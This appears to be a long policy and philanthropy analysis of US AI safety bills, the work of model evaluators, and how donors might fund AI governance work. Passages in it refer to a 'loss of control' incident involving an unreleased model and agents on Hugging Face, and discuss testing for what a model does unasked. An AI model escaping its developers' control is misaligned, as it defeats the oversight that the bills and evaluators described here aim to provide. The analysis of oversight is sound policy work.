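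The yearly auditor would check only whether a company follows its framework, while the licensed verifiers would judge whether the framework is good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its license if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. The developer would still choose its verifier, but a lenient verifier would risk its business.

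They would apply a weaker standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could use this standard to defend considerable risk, and much of the evidence about both the benefits and the risk would come from the developer.

The strongest power belongs to the Commerce Secretary, who may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if he finds in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who reaches that conclusion must refer the matter to him within 72 hours. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and he needs a new finding to renew it. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Fines for disobeying an order run up to $10 million per violation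 per day.

This bill is the only one of the four that would clearly have mattered in July. It counts "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, without requiring a death or injury as the state laws do. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in, although its lawyers could have argued over "loss of control," which the bill does not define. An emergency order could also have covered the unreleased model, but it is doubtful that the Secretary could have justified one. The order would have required a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

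The Under Secretary's office is the bill's weak point. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on *LessWrong*, objects that the office rests on a single line in the definitions. That line provides only that the Commerce Secretary shall appoint the official. The summary from Trahan's office lists nine sections, and none of them funds the office or gives the center a part in its work.

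Keeping the two apart has some merit, because companies may hand over unreleased models more readily to testers who can't fine them. But an Under Secretary without technical staff would struggle to tell a rigorous verifier from one that only seems rigorous, and the center employs people who could. Requiring the Under Secretary to consult the center on licensing and test methods would help without making the center a regulator.

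### Where the bills stood in December 2026

| Bill | Who would act | Binding on developers? | Covers loss of control? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The center | No | Only if the director chooses | Through committee in June; no floor vote by mid-September |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | The center | No | Indirectly | Introduced in August |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary, licensed verifiers, Commerce Secretary | Yes | Yes | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
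| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | No | In committee since November |

Any bill that has not become law will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December. The House had left in September until after the midterms, although more than 100 Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had argued that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

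Democrats won both chambers in the elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act both went to that committee, so their successors probably will too. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat. Whitesides is also co-chairing a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members.

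Trump is still president, however, and in September he dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans there to pass one. Overriding a veto would take about 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain for this reason.

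Incident reporting looks like the easiest subject for the two sides to agree on. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is already considering mandatory reports, and the FRONTIER Act would require them. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has proposed that developers report any loss of control over autonomous agents. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, has a plan closer to the center's work, under which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models.

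### What advocates asked for, and what they got

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) responded in friendly terms when the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025. In the statement MacKenzie published, ARI's president, Brad Carson, credited bipartisan support with keeping the institute's mission going. He then told lawmakers that their job was to make sure the center had "sufficient resources and authority".

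The friendly reading helped politically because it let Republicans support the center as their own project instead of defending one that Biden had started. A year later a Republican wrote the bill to make it permanent, and a Republican-chaired committee passed it unanimously. Nobody can show how much ARI contributed, since OpenAI also wanted a stronger center. But neither the bill nor the budget delivered what Carson had asked for. The center got up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 but no new authority, and its reports stopped that summer.

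Other groups asked for more or opposed the terms that Congress attached. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, opposed the June draft because it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. After the elections, the business group Leadership Now Project called for compulsory incident reports and government authority to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking for government support for an international effort to manage automated AI development. Whitesides presented his bill the next month as a direct response to the statement.

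The critics' clearest gain came on November 19, when Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would now leave more protective state laws in place. Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that she also planned to widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement.

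These changes are close to what the critics wanted, but Trahan's party had won a large majority two weeks earlier, and that may explain them better. ARI also deserves part of any credit, since it had run advertisements in Massachusetts against her preemption clause. It had supported the center while fighting the bill attached to it, so a group can do both.

Neither approach has produced a law. The friendly one led to a bill that everybody on the committee could vote for, partly because it requires so little of anyone. The demanding one won better terms, but the bill may have lost its Republican author. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and she may go ahead without him.

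### Would a statute last, get funded and be carried out?

A statute should be harder to undo than an executive order such as Biden's, which Trump revoked on his own. Trump would need a vote of Congress to abolish a center established by law or to formally move it out of NIST, though he could still ask its staff for private briefings.

H.R. 9363 would give the center only a temporary mandate, because it expires five years after enactment. A law signed in January 2027 would end in January 2032, three years after Trump's term. An executive order stays in force until a president revokes or replaces it, but this statute would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Advocates who want a lasting mandate should ask Congress to remove the expiry date, or at least to set it at ten years.

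There is less reason to expect Congress to fund the center adequately. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, but Congress decides the actual amount in separate appropriations bills. At the June vote, Obernolte called $20 million insufficient for the center's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the center's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money and promised to settle the number later.

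Congress is more generous to security agencies. In November, Senate appropriators recommended an increase of about $77 million for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to MeriTalk. That increase is more than seven times what the center received for fiscal 2026. Fees on large developers, which the June draft would have allowed, would make the center less dependent on yearly appropriations.

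The most doubtful part of the case is whether an administration would carry out the law. A statute can require the appointment of a director within three months, but it can't make the Commerce Secretary keep one, and the center lost two directors in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would rely on the same Secretary to appoint the Under Secretary and issue emergency orders. Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, complained about regulation when he renamed the center. The bill would not require him to issue emergency orders, and he might never do so.

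Even so, large developers would have to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor within a year of enactment, whether or not the Under Secretary had written any rules. State attorneys general who opted in could sue for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the extra duty on very large developers would stall if the Under Secretary licensed no verifiers, because they can only hire ones he has licensed. Congress could let verifiers with a recognized state qualification act until federal licensing begins. It could also require Senate confirmation of the Under Secretary, so that senators could question a candidate before he took office.

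### Would mandatory NSA review help?

The American AI Security Act would give the government the most power before a model's release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information on its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to judge whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations. A substantial change to a released model would require another review.

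This bill is much stronger and broader than the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking ability. Gottheimer is also right that outside evaluators, who generally lack clearances, cannot replace government testers on weapons. An organization worried mainly about biological weapons should support the bill if the only alternative were the present arrangement.

The bill would do almost nothing about loss of control. The NSA would study what a model could do for an attacker, not what it does unasked. Because the review comes only before a release, it would not have applied to the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face agents. The results would probably be classified, so the public might never learn why the NSA objected to a model or what the developer changed.

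The deadline is another weakness, because a developer may release its model if the government doesn't finish the review on time. This protects companies from an agency that stalls, but an administration opposed to regulation could disable the whole system by understaffing the NSA. Even a willing agency might not keep up with several developers each releasing several models a year. A public notice whenever a model was released without a completed review would at least let Congress see how often this happened.

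The bill would also reduce the center's role. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the NSA would do the testing, as it does under the executive order. The bill could legally conflict with the FRONTIER Act if Congress passed both, because the FRONTIER Act makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an NSA recommendation counts as such a restriction.

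A statute is attractive because it would last, but these limits would last with it. A later president could order the center to test for loss of control before models are released, but only Congress could make developers submit to the tests. Nonprofits that support the bill should therefore ask for changes before it passes: a second review in which the center examines what a model does without instructions, coverage of models that companies use only internally, and an unclassified summary of each result. Gottheimer and Lawler may be open to the second review, since they have also proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents.

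## How the responses compare, and how to divide money among them

A federal law like the FRONTIER Act would do more than any other response, but Congress hasn't passed one. Evaluators, state officials and European regulators are already working with weaker tools. A donor therefore has to weigh what a response could achieve against how soon it would start and how likely it is to happen.

### The seven responses side by side

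The table rates each response on the five functions and on the practical questions a donor would ask. The ratings are judgments about December 2026, except in the last row, which assumes that Congress passes the FRONTIER Act as introduced. "Cost" is roughly what a donor would have to spend to make a visible difference. Low means under $1 million, medium means a few million, and high means $10 million or more.

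| Response | Measuring danger | Publishing findings | Setting standards | Handling incidents | Compelling developers | Loss of control | Speed | Cost | Survives a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with AISI | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak | None | Strong | Months | Low | Probably |
| Working with the American center | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | None | Weak | Months | Low | Barely |
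| Independent evaluators | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | None | Strong | Months | High | Yes |
| Auditors that companies hire | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | None | Partial | Weeks | Low | Depends on the companies |
| State laws | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Now to 2028 | Medium | Yes, unless Congress preempts them |
| European AI Office | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Now | Low | Yes, if it resists American pressure |
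| Federal law | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Years | High | Yes |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Independent evaluators get only "partial" for measuring danger because they can't use classified weapons information, even though METR's work on AI agents is as good as any government's. The American center can use that information, but it has lost two directors and outsiders can't check its results.

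The Commission gets "strong" for compelling developers because of its legal powers, though by December 4 it had only demanded documents. If it drops the formal proceedings it reportedly plans against OpenAI and Anthropic, "partial" would be fairer. State laws get "partial" for loss of control because their definition of catastrophic risk includes it, but their incident rules mostly apply only when someone is killed or injured.

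AISI will probably survive, since it has already outlived the Conservative government that founded it, although no law protects it. The American center also survived a change of president, but with narrower duties and, by August 2026, without its public reports.

The best reason to combine the responses is that none is strong at both measuring danger and compelling developers. The four that depend on a company's consent can't compel anyone, and the three backed by law rely on other people's tests to show when action is needed.

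### Who pays for AI safety work

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Governance is not listed in these totals, so its grants for policy work may be additional.

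The best available estimate of funding for the whole field comes from *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its estimates for 11 funders add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. These estimates are often guesses, and the totals count some money twice when one funder gives to another. The digest also doesn't separate governance from research. The table shows six of the 11 funders.

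| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical research, security and fieldbuilding, plus AI policy |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million | Research, communications and advocacy on regulation |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people |
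| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Reducing extinction risk, including through limits on AI such as off-switches and liability laws |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the total in both years, so its reasoning matters most. It thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. It also expects many new donors, and it wants organizations to be large enough to use their money well when it arrives. Because hiring takes time, it values a dollar today more than a dollar in two years. Its recent grants include $160 million for the new alignment research organization Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for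 Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

Coefficient Giving's policy work has a different rationale. Caleb Watney, who took over its American AI policy program in July, wants philanthropy to help build "wise, capable institutions — many of which don't exist yet", according to *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). A recent call for governance proposals covered model evaluations, standards, regulation, liability, company policies and international cooperation, according to the grant directory Granted AI.

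Other funders back work that Coefficient Giving might neglect. In its first nine months, Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organizations, some of which do advocacy. In Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis and Macroscopic offered about $10 million for work on countries other than the United States and China. The two funders think these countries could serve as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers of agreements.

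Lobbying gets much less money. *stop donating to ai safety research*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety group organized for lobbying spent $310,000. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the industry lobbies on every AI issue, not just safety. Private foundations, most donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for later gifts to charity) and company matching programs largely can't support groups organized for lobbying. A commenter replied that charities doing advocacy, such as PauseAI, are short of money too. On that view, large funders avoid advocacy itself, not just groups with a particular legal form.

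According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few advisers can find and vet projects for them. A small donor who can judge a project personally may therefore do more good than the size of the gift suggests.

### New money from AI companies' employees

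Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company plans to put another 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into its own Public Benefit Fund. It also matches employees' gifts of stock. Many of the 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

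Much of this money will go to causes such as global health. But even 1% of the co-founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, or about what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year.

The donors have a conflict of interest because they work for Anthropic, which evaluators are supposed to judge. Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so reporting on this subject also depends on the same few donors.

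Nonprofits have responded in different ways. METR refuses these donations, whereas Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. In March, Transformer found that FAR.AI, which leads Europe's CBRN contract, had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees.

Donors can also shape the field without asking recipients for anything. *ea as a moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's employees share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company's success, so their separate gifts will tend to favor the same kinds of work, though it concedes that drug company employees often donate to critics of their industry. Recipients also adapt to donors, as Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*: "Nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is."

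There is some evidence against the worst fears about funders' influence. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI has nevertheless downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranks first among the 12 companies SaferAI rates, but SaferAI publishes its methods, so readers can check whether the ranking is deserved.

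It makes sense to match donors with projects. Anthropic's employees could pay for alignment research, training, tests of open models or work on biological defense, where independence from Anthropic matters less. Donors without a stake in an AI company could pay for evaluators and auditors. Even Coefficient Giving isn't fully independent of Anthropic, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. He and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit from it personally, but its value still depends on Anthropic's.

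### Do private evaluators replace government or prepare the way for it?

There is little sign so far that private evaluators have crowded out public ones. METR received large donations in 2026, and the British government still increased AISI's budget. The American center declined while private evaluators grew, but the cause may have run the other way, with donors giving more to evaluators because they saw Washington losing interest.

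Competition for staff is a more direct form of crowding out. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, used to be AISI's chief scientist. A $160 million grant lets Resolution offer salaries and computing power that a government department would struggle to match. If Resolution hires mainly from AISI or the American center, some of the grant will end up weakening government testing. Donors could limit the damage by funding training in the field and by letting staff take leave to work in government.

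The opposite argument is that private evaluators make strong laws possible. Illinois' audit rule and the FRONTIER Act both rely on outside experts, and legislators can't sensibly require an audit that nobody knows how to carry out. SecureBio, for example, already had a virology test when the European Commission needed help with CBRN risks.

A law requiring every large developer to pay for an audit could also solve the evaluators' money problem, and donors could then spend their money on something else. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Independent evaluators and governments seem more likely to complement each other than to crowd each other out, provided that evaluators share their methods and governments use them.

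### Can a group work with an institute and still criticize it?

A contract can limit what an evaluator publishes, as when Transluce agreed not to publish results about OpenAI's internal models. Outsiders can read such a term and allow for it, but an evaluator's own caution is harder to detect. Readers know that caution affected the drafting of the Hugging Face report only because the investigators admitted it.

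Evaluators may also be protecting other people. According to CNBC, two of the employees OpenAI fired in October believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. An evaluator who hears something alarming from an employee now has to consider how publishing it might affect that person.

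Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the American center but opposed the bill attached to it. It had no access to unreleased models, so it did not risk losing any. An organization that depends on such access has more reason to hold back, so a funder should not rely on it for the toughest criticism.

A funder would do better to pay one group to work inside the institutions and another to criticize them. Much of the critic's information will come from the inside group, so the funder should require that group to publish what it was allowed to examine, which would let the critic see what the group missed.

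### What could make several responses fail together

Spreading money over several responses reduces risk only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Four of the seven depend on companies giving outsiders access. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those four has a 20% chance of losing access in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four fail that year is 0.16%. But if there is a 10% chance that the companies withdraw access from everybody at once, perhaps on legal advice or at the White House's request, the probability that all four fail is at least 10%.

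This year's events fall between the two cases. The White House's attempt in September to keep new models from AISI affected OpenAI and Anthropic at once, but Anthropic gave METR much better access the following month. Donors who want real insurance should put some of their money into responses that don't need consent, such as tests of open models, state enforcement or European regulation.

Evaluators and campaigners could also lose their donors at the same time if AI stocks crashed. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of AI companies. She cites an estimate by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that wealth from AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public.

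This happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable fund could not keep its promises to nonprofits. Anthropic at least has a real product and real revenue. Nonprofits can protect themselves by holding reserves in cash instead of AI stock, and by hiring only for the years that donors have already funded. Coefficient Giving is also becoming a little less dependent on one family. It directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

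### A worked example: evaluators or a campaign?

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a donor has $10 million, which could pay for either three years of evaluation worth 3 units of benefit or a campaign to pass a law that would be worth 30 units. The campaign's expected benefit is 30 multiplied by the increase in the law's chance of passing. An increase of 10 percentage points gives 3 units, the same as the evaluation, so the campaign is the better choice only if it raises the chance by more than 10 points.

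Now suppose the law would be worth only half as much, 15 units, without evaluators to carry it out. If nobody else pays for evaluators, the campaign has to raise the law's chance of passing by more than 20 points to be the better use of the money. This assumes the law has no chance without the campaign. If it had a 20% chance anyway, funding evaluators would also add to the law's expected value, and the campaign would have to raise the chance by more than 40 points.

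The donor could also split the money. The next table assumes that the full campaign adds 15 points and a half-sized one adds 7.5, and that $5 million is enough to keep the evaluators the law needs.

| How the donor spends $10 million | Nobody else funds evaluators | Others already fund evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| All on evaluators | 3 units | 3 units |
| Half on each | 3.75 units | 3.75 units |
| All on the campaign | 2.25 units | 4.5 units |

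The right choice depends on what other donors fund. Splitting the money is best if the evaluators would otherwise close, but if they are already funded, the donor should put everything into the campaign. METR, Redwood and Epoch currently have large grants, so a new donor is closer to the second case.

It is much harder to know whether $10 million could add 10 points. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that overriding a veto would be hard without watering the bill down. If the president vetoed the bill, a campaign could have won several more senators without changing the outcome. Wiblin sees better prospects for popular measures such as protecting AI companies' models from theft, and for adding AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass.

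Narrower laws are easier to pass but worth less. If a law requiring incident reports were worth 10 units, a campaign would have to raise its chance of passing by more than 30 percentage points to be a better use of money than the evaluators. That would be impossible if the bill already had an 80% chance. Support from companies may raise the chances of a broader law. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that Dario Amodei published a second essay around the start of December describing five things AI legislation needs. A donor should ask whether a bill would pass without its help before paying for a campaign.

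### When to specialize

A small donor should usually fund one response, because a $500,000 gift divided among all seven would barely pay for a junior employee on each. Coefficient Giving should spread its money, because it provides so much of the field's funding that if it didn't fund a response, others might not make up the difference. Its later grants to any one group are also likely to do less good than its first. Smaller donors should look for what it has left out.

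Skills matter as much as money in deciding what work an organization should do. SecureBio knows how to test whether a model can help with dangerous biology, and it would waste that knowledge by becoming a lobbying group. A policy group with good contacts in the Illinois legislature should not try to build its own test suite. An organization should add a second kind of work when one kind helps with the other. For example, an evaluator's experience makes its advice on an auditing law more credible.

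The donor's legal form also matters, because the tax limits on lobbying bind charities and private foundations but not individuals. Individuals do lose a deduction when they give to a lobbying group instead of a charity. *stop donating to ai safety research* gives an example under federal tax rules for 2026. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs the donor the same as giving $658,750 to a lobbying group.

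The deduction raises the break-even point in the earlier example. A donor in the same tax position could give about $6.6 million to the campaign for the same after-tax cost as a $10 million gift to evaluators. If the campaign's effect is proportional to its budget, the full $10 million campaign would have to add more than 15 points to break even, up from 10. Capital gains tax would change the calculation for Anthropic employees who give shares directly. Company matching also gives employees a reason to choose charities, which probably steers more of their money toward research.

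### Should private groups do this work at all?

Some critics think that how to divide the money is the wrong question, because protecting the public from catastrophe is the government's job. Voters can remove a minister who neglects that job, but not donors like Moskovitz or Tallinn. Critics quoted by CNBC compare letting AI companies write their own rules to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. This objection partly applies to philanthropy funded by the same companies. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, for example, will be a company that Anthropic owns, not a foundation that must publish its tax returns, according to The New Indian Express.

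The usual reply is that the government isn't doing the job. After the American center stopped publishing its reports, the public had to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts for anything METR didn't provide. Private groups can also prepare for when a government wants to do more, which is Watney's argument for building institutions now.

This reply is convincing for measuring danger and publishing findings, because an evaluator that makes a mistake can't force anyone to act on it, and others can dispute its results. It is less convincing for setting standards. Private experts can draft a standard, but a public body should decide how much risk people have to accept. Only governments should have the power to compel developers.

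The critics' objection would still hold if private evaluators permanently replaced government testing. Donors can guard against this by paying for tests that a public agency could take over, with published methods and staff who are free to join the agency. Once a government runs a test reliably and publishes the results, donors should stop paying for it.
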